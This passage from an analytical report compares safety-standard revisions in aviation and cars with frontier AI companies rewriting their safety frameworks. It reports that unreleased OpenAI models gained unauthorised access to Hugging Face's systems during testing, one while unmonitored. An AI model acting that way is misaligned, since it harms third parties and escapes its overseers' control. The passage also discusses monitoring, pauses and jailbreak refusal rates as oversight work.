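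The model can still affect the risk at level C. The trip calculated earlier fails on about one demand in 230. If the old controller nearly overfilled the tank once in 10 years, an overflow would happen about once in 2,300 years. If the new model nearly overfills it every two years, an overflow would happen about once in 460 years, even with the same trip. A conventional backup also needs a simple danger signal, such as a high liquid level. The runway network has no such signal, though engineers could compare its answer with satellite navigation.

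TR 5469 divides the work on Class II AI technology into acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and human knowledge, and using the model to produce outputs. Developers decide which properties matter at each stage, then choose methods and acceptance criteria for them. This is more flexible than IEC 61508's graded tables, but assessors again have to judge whether the chosen methods are enough.

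### Requirements for AI and a third edition

A technical specification, TS 22440, will turn this advice into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the German project for Part 1 started on 26 February 2025, and describes the document as one to use with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and further stages remained before publication.

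IEC 61508 is close to a third edition. The IEC registered the final draft of Part 2, on hardware and systems, on 29 May 2026, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* lists 13 November as the close of voting. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition, about 17 years after the second. A fourth edition may come sooner, since a 2025 voting draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), proposed a stability date of 2028.

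### Why regulators want frozen models

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It regards learning AI as a subject for research, and the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 excludes learning AI. The 2023 draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469 likewise warned that continuous improvement undermines testing, because a model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested.

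The argument for freezing the model is strong. If 200 aircraft each kept training their own runway network, the airline would soon have 200 different networks, and the results of the original 30,000 test approaches would not apply to any of them. One aircraft could learn something dangerous from a week of unusual weather. After an incident, investigators can rerun a frozen model on the recorded images, but if the model had kept training, they would also need the exact version that was running at the time.

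A frozen network can't adjust when an airport changes its runway lights, and it repeats any mistake on every aircraft until the manufacturer installs an approved update. Manufacturers can recover much of the benefit of learning by collecting images in service, retraining the network on the ground and submitting the new version for approval. How quickly they do this will depend on the cost of approval. If a minor update requires another 30,000 approaches, they may leave a known weakness in place for years. The FAA accepts that assurance work limits how often models can be updated, and wants assurance methods that are proportionate to the change. A cheaper way to approve small updates would probably improve safety more than allowing models to learn in flight.

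Freezing a model ensures only that the evidence describes the model on the aircraft. It does not fill gaps in the original data, so a network trained without examples of snow-covered runways is just as unprepared for them after ten years in service.

The restriction to labelled examples excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. Regulators and engineers have less experience of assuring such models, which is the better reason to exclude them. The case against learning in flight doesn't justify the exclusion, because engineers can freeze these models after training too. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis by 30 June 2027 of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning.

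## Frontier AI companies rewriting their own safety frameworks

Aviation regulators can insist on frozen models because no airliner carries passengers without their approval. Frontier AI companies in the United States need no such approval to train or release a model. Since 2023 they have written their own rules, called safety frameworks, in which each company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

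For example, a company might decide that a model able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon needs filters that block requests for such help, and tighter security to prevent theft of its weights. If these safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the non-profit AI testing group METR, counted twelve companies with published frameworks before the rewrites of 2026. METR found that the frameworks contained conditions for halting development, testing schedules, and plans for oversight and updates, in addition to thresholds and safeguards. The companies also said they would test models thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating their capabilities.

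### A standard with one author

The frameworks' thresholds work rather like the integrity levels in IEC 61508, in that greater potential harm brings stricter requirements. In their Oxford study, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks with ISO's risk management standards. Those standards describe a general cycle of identifying, assessing and treating risks, and each organisation chooses its own criteria. The frameworks cover only a few catastrophic risks, but they specify in advance which safeguards particular capabilities require.

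The main difference is that a company can change its framework without asking anyone outside, whereas just over a quarter of the voting countries can hold up an ISO standard. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The company also writes the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges the results.

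Companies can revise their own frameworks quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, while IEC 61508 took 12 years to go from its first edition to its second. But a standards committee has to answer every comment on a draft, including some from people who gain nothing from a weaker rule.

### OpenAI and the Astra model

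OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it, even if it never plans to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was about to release. During a test earlier that summer, other unreleased OpenAI models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

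On 18 August, OpenAI responded to both events with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it.

Press accounts emphasised the document's age. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But OpenAI had revised it only 16 months before the announcement, so age alone doesn't explain the problem.

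A better explanation is that the framework required safeguards during development too late, only once a model reached the Critical level. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, and it was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. The models that were involved were therefore below that level, yet they caused harm before their release. Carmakers had a similar problem with ISO 26262, which covered faults but not a brake that worked as designed and stopped the car for a drinks can.

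OpenAI had also underestimated what a model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company's monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test that used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped. Thresholds are generally vulnerable to such underestimates, because safeguards that depend on a company's estimate of a model don't start if the estimate is too low.

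In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

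### Releasing a Critical model under the old framework

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company reached this decision. Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing benchmark, so the test could no longer measure how capable the model was. Some of the answers might also have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts assessed Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system.

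OpenAI then judged Astra ready for release under the existing framework, because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework puts no number on "sufficiently". In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability:

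1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 per cent

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters, account checks and monitoring. The calculation still shows that a high refusal rate alone doesn't establish safety. Someone has to explain how the layers work together and what happens when one fails, as in a safety case.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term aim and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make the practice official.

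In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company uses from research through internal use to public release. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union.

There is also a dispute about who looks after the framework within OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. In both accounts, senior specialists handle separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI said that they all report to its head of safety.

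### Anthropic's first revisions

Anthropic called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left those from ASL-4 upwards largely undefined, because nobody knew what models at those levels would be like.

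In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety framework and found that it had missed some of the requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning while models were still a sixfold increase in scale away from being dangerous.

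Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Whether this was safe depended on whether the safety margin covered the growth in models between tests. If the effective scale of models grows ninefold each year, a figure Anthropic later used as an example, it grows threefold in six months, which is within a sixfold margin. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same review that its methods could not confidently predict the margin it was relying on.

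Anthropic both tightened and loosened its safety framework in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements by excluding sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company called the May change a minor revision. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month.

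### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version has two sets of safeguards, one that the company plans to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious one that it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help an expert team develop new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, but it recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not get significant help. Making that argument would probably require security near the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

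Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry recommendations on its own, although it makes some commitments that apply if competitors do the same. It added risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial could provide better evidence, but took so long that more powerful models were available before it finished.

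The other reasons concern the world outside the company. Governments had moved slowly and had come to prioritize competitiveness. Some safeguards planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. For example, RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the latest version found on its site, effective from 8 July, adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

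The new text soon needed clarifying as well. One threshold depended on AI doubling the rate of AI progress, and some readers thought this could mean doubling the productivity of researchers. The two can differ a good deal. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a combined gain of 9. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one:

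9 × 9 = 81

If AI doubled the pace of work on methods but did not affect the supply of computing, the methods would improve ninefold and the combined gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9). That is only one and a half times the normal rate, so two assessors could have disagreed about whether a model had passed the threshold. Anthropic settled the question within six weeks by choosing the stricter test for passing it.

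Anthropic changed two capability thresholds between its first risk reports, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists both. Without such a list, readers could think a model was safer than in the previous report when only the threshold had changed.

### Google DeepMind's updates

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and new versions in February and September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 and explained that the company was covering more kinds of risk and improving how it assessed them. In July, the company's *Frontier Safety* page listed version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the latest.

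Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) without a press release, which leaves outsiders with less evidence of why it made the changes. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement overall, partly because it raises a security standard, but criticises its thin new section on governance and its continued reliance on the company's own judgment.

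### Four kinds of reason

The companies' reasons fall into four groups. Technical misfit means models now create a danger the rule did not cover. Measurement failure means tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The other two groups are competition and cost, and cost includes safeguards that one company could not achieve at any reasonable price. A dash in the table means the company gave no main reason of that kind.

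| Revision | Technical misfit | Measurement failure | Competition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 2024 | – | Tests could not predict the safety margin | – | Three-month test schedule led to rushed work |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, 2025 | More kinds of risk to cover | Risk assessment needed refining | – | – |
| Anthropic 3.0, 2026 | Models can now use computers and act by themselves | Thresholds ambiguous and laboratory trials too slow | A lone pause could leave less careful developers in front | Highest safeguards may be beyond one company |
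| OpenAI rewrite, announced 2026 | Harm can occur during training and testing | Company underestimated a model | – | – |

Competition has since become a larger part of OpenAI's argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described a later pause in training and testing as harmful to its competitive position. OpenAI proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards before exceeding agreed limits, but did not define the limits or explain how to pass the first check.

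In most of the earlier cases, committees cited technical misfit or measurement failure. Competition has little to do with whether a rule fits the technology. Even when a threshold describes a danger accurately, a company may not want to follow it if its rivals don't.

### The charge that companies loosened binding rules

Critics of version 3 argue that Anthropic gave up its most important commitment when it was about to matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company abandoned many earlier promises, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

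In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

In August, Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its rules. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

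That is a fair answer to anyone who thought the promise was permanent. But it doesn't show that the promise had stopped making sense, since a company can follow its own procedure for changing a rule and still make a bad change.

Defenders can also point out that Anthropic then completed one of its public goals, an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it tested the system against the results of a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. This was a demanding comparison, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

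In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also stopped the general release of new advanced models while safety work caught up. So the company was still willing to stop after version 3 of its policy. But it chose when to stop and can choose when to start again, whereas the old policy set a condition in advance.

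### Telling an outgrown rule from an inconvenient one

A rule can be both outgrown and inconvenient, and a company's motives are hard to observe from outside. Other evidence is easier to check.

| Evidence | If models have outgrown the rule | If the rule has become inconvenient |
|---|---|---|
| First record of the problem | Well before the rule would delay a model | Just before it would delay one |
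| Independent testers | They find the same problem in the same data | They can apply the rule without much difficulty |
| Replacement | Guards against the same harm in another way | Drops the protection or makes it optional |
| Old and new rules applied to past models | The new rule catches at least as many dangerous cases | The new rule lets more of them through |
| Return to the old rule | The company states in advance what would justify it | The company gives no such conditions |

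No single row is decisive. For example, staff may first find a real problem just before a release because that is when they test a model most thoroughly. The fourth row is the most useful because outsiders could repeat the comparison if the company published its test results.

Anthropic's complaint about measurement scores well on the first row of the table. The company recorded weaknesses in its tests in October 2024, 16 months before version 3. On 10 February 2026 it also reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Version 3 followed two weeks later, which fits the critics' account of the timing. But Anthropic had published the kind of risk analysis required for a model that crossed the threshold, so it was not simply trying to avoid that work.

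Ambiguous test results don't justify dropping the pause, because a company can assume that the model is dangerous and add the safeguards, as Anthropic did for ASL-3. The highest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve, but that is also a weak reason to drop the pause, because the original policy required one in that situation.

The case for dropping the pause therefore depends on competition. Anthropic's prediction may be correct, but it concerns how rivals will behave, not whether the rule fits the models. Testing it would mean checking whether, when one company stops, others with weaker safeguards gain ground and make the world less safe. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic offer a small chance to do this, though a few weeks may be too short to reveal much. Anthropic has a good case that its thresholds needed revision, but until there is better evidence, its case that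 it had outgrown its commitment to pause is much weaker.

The timing of the May 2025 narrowing of ASL-3 security looks worse, because the standard first applied that same month. Anthropic could answer suspicion about the timing with internal records from well before then showing that its staff had concluded that defence against skilled insiders was unnecessary at that level.

OpenAI's August changes look much more like a response to an outgrown rule. An incident exposed a gap, and the company added safeguards that took time and computing power. A firmer judgment will have to wait for the new framework. Outsiders could then check whether the framework would still classify Astra as Critical, and whether it would have required monitoring of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident.

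## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy 16 months after it first recorded weaknesses in its tests, whereas 17 years passed between HSE's booklet on microprocessors and the IEC's publication of the first parts of IEC 61508. The table compares all seven cases. The last row uses version 3 of Anthropic's policy because OpenAI had not published its rewritten framework by early December 2026.

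| Case | Assumption that failed | Who noticed | First documented concern | Decision to respond | Publication | Revision lag | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable electronics | Engineers can list the ways equipment fails | HSE | 1981 | By 1990 | 1998 | 17 years | New standard |
| Aircraft software | Tests that run every line also exercise everything the line can do | Developers and the FAA | 1998 | December 2004 | December 2011 | 13 years | Light revision and supplements |
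| 787 batteries | Rules for older batteries cover the main dangers | FAA, once Boeing announced its plans | September 2004 | March 2006 | October 2007 | 3 years | Special condition |
| Driver assistance | A system without faults is safe enough | A US government reviewer, then engineers at Bosch and TÜV SÜD | 2012 | By early 2017 | January 2019 | 7 years | PAS, then new standard |
| Driverless vehicles | A driver can take over | Koopman and Wagner | 2016 | 2018 | April 2020 | 4 years | New standard |
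| Machine learning in aircraft | People write programs from detailed requirements | An industry research group and a joint committee | May 2020 | 2019 | Due 31 December 2026 | Over 6 years | New standard beside the old core |
| Frontier AI (Anthropic) | Tests can show whether a model has crossed a threshold | Anthropic | October 2024 | Not published | February 2026 | 16 months | Rewrite |

Each lag starts with the earliest dated document found that explains why the existing rules would not suit the new technology. It ends with the first text developers could use to deal with the problem, even if that text was provisional or covered only one aircraft. The committee on machine learning in aircraft began work before anyone had published a detailed account of the problem, so its decision date comes before the date of that account.

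The median lag is about seven years. Only Anthropic's first concern came from anything like a scheduled review.

### How much the dates matter

Other reasonable dates would change most of the lags, some of them a great deal.

| Case | Shortest lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable electronics | 6 years, if HSE's 1987 guidelines count as the response | 19 years, to the last parts of IEC 61508 |
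| Aircraft software | 7 years, from an expert meeting in autumn 2004 | 15 years, to recognition by regulators in 2013 |
| 787 batteries | 18 months, from an FAA issue paper of March 2006 | 17 years, from car-battery research in 2000 to the revised DO-311 |
| Driver assistance | 7 years, as above | 11 years, from the review of the draft in 2011 to the full standard |
| Driverless vehicles | 2 years, from the Tempe crash | 4 years, as above |
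| Machine learning in aircraft | Over 5 years, from the Statement of Concerns | At least 7 years, from the committee's start |
| Frontier AI (Anthropic) | 2 weeks, from its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 months, from the first version of the policy |

The starting date for aircraft software is debatable because, according to Hayhurst, Holloway and Knight, the people at the 1998 workshop had come to discuss cost and schedule, not any particular technology. Elliott (2011), in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, dates the start of work on the FAA's object-oriented handbook to 2000, which would make the lag 11 years. RTCA invited American and European experts to a meeting in autumn 2004. According to Watrous (2005), in *Software Specs*, they took three days to agree that DO-178B needed an update. RTCA published the update seven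 years later.

For the batteries, the end date matters more, because the FAA was quicker to deal with one aircraft than to replace the general rule. It wrote special conditions for the 787 in three years, and had adopted similar ones for the Airbus A380 ten months earlier. But the FAA's *Guidance on Testing and Installation of Rechargeable Lithium Battery and Battery Systems* (2015) came out 11 years after Boeing announced its plans, and the agency still wrote special conditions for individual projects after that. One set, in FAA (2017), took effect six weeks before the deadline for comments, which suggests that the exception had become routine.

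Whichever dates one picks, aircraft software took longer than driverless vehicles: at least seven years against at most four.

In the three cases with a reasonably clear decision date after the first concern, about half the time from concern to publication passed before the decision to act. Aircraft software took more than six years to reach a decision and seven more to reach publication. The 787 conditions took 18 months and then another 18, and UL 4600 took about two years and then two more. With only three cases, this could be chance. If the pattern is real, shorter ballots and comment periods can reduce only the time after the decision.

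### Five possible signals

An engineer who wanted to know early that a technology had outgrown a standard could watch for several signs.

| Signal | Where it appeared | Did it come before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation papers pile up | Aircraft software; Anthropic on a small scale | No known harm followed |
| Projects negotiate exceptions one by one | Aircraft software, 787 batteries, machine learning in aircraft | Yes, for the batteries |
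| The scope leaves out the main hazard | Driver assistance, OpenAI; partly driverless vehicles | Yes, for OpenAI and driverless vehicles |
| Developers produce the required evidence, but it persuades nobody | Programmable electronics, aircraft software, machine learning in aircraft, Anthropic | Unclear for programmable electronics; no known harm in the others |
| An accident occurs | Programmable electronics, 787 batteries, driverless vehicles, OpenAI | No |

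Interpretation papers are a weak signal that a technology has outgrown a standard, since any widely used standard raises questions. They are a stronger signal when they repeatedly address the same technology, as the papers on object-oriented programs did. They don't necessarily save work later. The DO-178C committee first planned to turn the FAA's handbook into a supplement, but Elliott, a Boeing engineer, recalls two years of little progress before new people took over and abandoned the handbook.

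One-by-one exceptions appeared in all three aviation cases and in none of the others. Manufacturers negotiate exceptions only when somebody can refuse to approve their product, so where nobody can, a lack of exceptions doesn't show that the standard still fits the technology. Negotiation can also hide weak evidence. The NTSB found that several Boeing and Airbus models had to meet the same battery conditions as the 787, but that the FAA had agreed a separate way of showing compliance for each programme. Without a common test, nobody could easily see that one programme's evidence was weaker than another's.

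A gap in scope is easier to spot, because anyone can read the scope clause. But most standards leave something out, and another document often covers it. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (Graydon and Holloway, 2015) points out that DO-178C excludes all safety analysis and relies on a separate process for the whole aircraft. ISO 26262's exclusion was more serious because no companion standard dealt with a brake that worked as designed but misread the road. The FAA's fire rule for flammable fluids also had a gap. The agency had never applied it to batteries, because the liquid in older ones doesn't burn, but the 787 conditions extended it to lithium-ion batteries before any flew on the aircraft.

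The signal about unpersuasive evidence can miss a problem, as it did when Boeing, its suppliers and the FAA all found the 787's nail test persuasive. A better check is whether a bad product could produce the same evidence. An untrained neural network achieves full code coverage, and so does an autopilot that reads metres as feet. A battery in which fire can spread from cell to cell passes a nail test at 15°C. Engineers can run this check before any accident if they can think of a suitable bad product.

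Accidents were seldom the first warning. Koopman and Wagner wrote about the absence of a human driver two years before the Tempe crash, and car-battery researchers knew that thermal runaway could spread 13 years before the Boston fire. HSE published its booklet well before its studies of computer-related incidents. OpenAI is probably the exception, since the intrusion at Hugging Face seems to have exposed the gap in its framework.

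### Why the responses differed

A regulator that can block a product can get the safety conditions for that product settled quickly. Boeing needed the FAA's approval, so both sides had a reason to agree on the battery conditions. But the FAA had the same power over aircraft software, and revising the software standard still took 13 years. Special agreements may slow a general revision, because a manufacturer that already has its own approval has less reason to spend years on a committee. Watrous reports that the FAA was judging model-based methods case by case in 2005, when DO-178B gave little guidance on them. Developers could therefore use the new methods, with some extra effort, while the committee argued.

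Developers' wishes seem to affect when a revision starts more than when it ends, and they are poor evidence that a rule no longer fits. Toolmakers and avionics companies wanted credit for new methods under DO-178C, and Elliott records that both the FAA and its European counterpart wanted a revision in 2004, but they still needed near-unanimous agreement on the text. Anthropic also wanted its revision, and no outsider had a vote on it.

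The form of each response, more than its speed, depended on whether the core of the old standard still applied. Most of DO-178B still made sense for object-oriented programs, so the committee added supplements. The special conditions for the 787 replaced only the four paragraphs of the battery rule that didn't suit lithium-ion cells. Driverless cars undermined an assumption that ran throughout ISO 26262, so UL wrote a new standard.

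More field experience did not bring a faster revision in these cases. Aviation had decades of experience with certified software, and supporters of DO-178B cited its good record as a reason to change little. UL's panel had almost no experience of driverless operation and finished in less than two years, but its standard did not set an acceptable level of risk, the part where experience would have helped most.

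Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of four influences, especially when the industries also differ in their laws, voting rules and committee sizes.

### Cases that are missing

In all seven cases, somebody responded or is preparing to. The set leaves out standards that a technology has outgrown without anyone noticing, and standards that critics wrongly declared obsolete. The cases can therefore show how often a signal appeared before a needed revision, but not how often the same signal appears when nothing is wrong.

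The difference is large. Suppose that 10 of 100 standards no longer fit their technology, and that a signal appears in 8 of those 10. If it also appears in 27 of the 90 sound standards, a committee that sees it has only a 23 per cent chance of having an outgrown standard:

8 / (8 + 27) ≈ 23 per cent

If the signal appears in only 9 of the sound standards, the chance that a standard showing it has been outgrown rises to 47 per cent. The seven cases are evidence about how often the signal appears in outgrown standards, assumed here to be 8 out of 10, but not about how often it appears in sound ones. To estimate that, someone would have to pick standards without knowing their history and count the signals in each.

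Developers' complaints about the cost and value of MC/DC may have been unfounded. The committee kept MC/DC, and the formal methods group later had to account for benefits that critics of MC/DC had overlooked.

The battery case looks different depending on when one assesses it. In 2012 it would have been the best example in the table of a regulator acting early. After the two failures in 2013, the same record looked like a series of missed warnings.

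Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer. In a 2006 report, the NTSB told the FAA that its procedures did not ensure that assumptions made during certification were "adequately and continuously assessed" in light of experience. In the same report, the NTSB called the certification process sound and said it produced a high level of safety. A reader in 2006 could reasonably have taken more notice of that than of the criticism, which reads like a prediction after the Boston fire.

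Written predictions are better evidence, though committees seldom make them. Elliott made one in 2011, saying that the group thought its supplement would also suit functional languages, a different style of programming, and that "we'll find out in 10 years".

### Whether the standards worked in the first place

A technology can outgrow a standard only if the standard once did some good, and for software that is hard to establish. Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on the problem in 2014 and found little compelling evidence that software safety standards work, and little agreement on what "work" means. They don't accept aviation's good safety record as proof, because careful developers might follow the standard and build safe software without the standard being what makes it safe. Several participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

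The workshop produced four main ideas about what a working standard does. A new technology can stop a standard from doing one of these things without affecting another. The runway-finding network from the aircraft cases illustrates all four.

| What the standard is supposed to do | Does DO-178C still do it for the network? |
|---|---|
| Limit uncertainty about how the software behaves | Poorly, because full coverage says almost nothing about the network |
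| Prevent or catch particular known mistakes | Only in the ordinary code around the network |
| Make developers more competent, or keep out incompetent ones | Partly, since careful planning and record-keeping still help |
| Give certifiers leverage over developers | Yes, because the FAA can still refuse approval |

Two engineers who want different things from DO-178C could therefore disagree about whether machine learning has outgrown it. Graydon and Holloway give a simpler example of the second purpose. A ban on most backward jumps may have prevented errors in programs written in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The ban makes no sense in most modern languages, although a standard that included it could still have other uses.

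This uncertainty also limits what we can conclude from the revision lags, since nobody has shown that faster revision prevented harm in these cases. Two battery failures followed the FAA's three-year response, while aircraft software kept its good safety record through a 13-year revision. The two technologies differ too much for this comparison to count against fast revision, but a short lag is not evidence of safety either.

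### Too early or too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described a dilemma that fits these cases. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

The history of DO-178 fits the second half of the dilemma. By Elliott's dates, the committees spent about two years on the first version, two on DO-178A, three on DO-178B and nearly seven on DO-178C. More companies relied on the text each time, so more had something to lose from a change. The later documents were also longer and their committees larger, which would have slowed the work anyway.

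The first half of Collingridge's dilemma fits these cases less well. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies assumptions about timing, knowledge and power behind the dilemma. In several of these cases the knowledge existed early, but the people who had it were not making the decision. Car-battery researchers understood internal short circuits four years before Boeing approached the FAA, so nobody had to predict the problem. The NTSB thought that consulting those researchers might have led the FAA to require the missing test.

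One good argument against revising early is that a committee that writes detailed requirements for an immature technology may tie everyone to its first guess. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains the legal version of this problem. A precise rule, such as a speed limit, takes more work to write than a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, but is easier to apply. When the technology changes quickly, the work of rewriting the precise rule discourages people from updating it. On this argument, an early standard should set broad goals, as UL 4600 does, even though assessors will then disagree more often about what meets them.

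*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about lock-in, arguing that early agreement on definitions and measurements prevents it. It cites the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, when twenty nations set common rules before incompatible systems had spread. The example is sound, but compatibility is an easier problem than safety. Almost any shared telegraph code is better than none, whereas a shared safety test that misses the main hazard can give everyone false confidence. Agreeing early on how to measure something is less risky than setting an early limit on how much of it is safe.

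Revision also costs money and can introduce mistakes. Companies have to retrain staff and rewrite procedures, and projects already under way may have to satisfy two editions. According to Foord, Gulland and Howard, the first edition of IEC 61508 improved awareness of functional safety but also created problems, many of which the IEC fixed only in 2010.

The loss of experience may be the most serious drawback of revising a standard. Engineers and assessors learn over many projects where a standard is weak, and some of that knowledge loses its value when the text changes. A committee that doesn't know why the old requirements worked may also remove one that mattered. Graydon and Holloway warn that even seemingly harmless changes in practice could disrupt whatever has been keeping systems safe.

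Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain his term "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves wrong. Several of the responses have a low control cost. A special condition applies to one design, a PAS expires after six years, and a committee can withdraw a supplement without reopening the core. Each lets a committee act on incomplete knowledge without putting the whole standard at risk.

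A measure that is easy to reverse can still last for many years because nobody has to revisit it. This happened with the FAA's reliance on special conditions for lithium batteries.

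## When to revise safety standards for frontier AI

Scheduled reviews played little part in the earlier cases, but legislators and committees have put review dates in most of their rules for frontier AI.

| Text | What comes up for review | When |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | The whole standard | 2028, on ISO's five-year cycle |
| EU AI Act | Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year |
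| EU AI Act | Headings of the high-risk list, transparency rules and supervision | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| EU AI Act | The whole law | By 2 August 2029, then every four years |
| EU AI Act | Computing threshold for the most capable models | When necessary |
| EU Code of Practice | The whole code | At least every two years |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company's own framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
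| California's SB 53 | Each large developer's own framework | At least once a year |
| California's SB 53 | Definitions of the models and developers it covers | Every year from 2027 |

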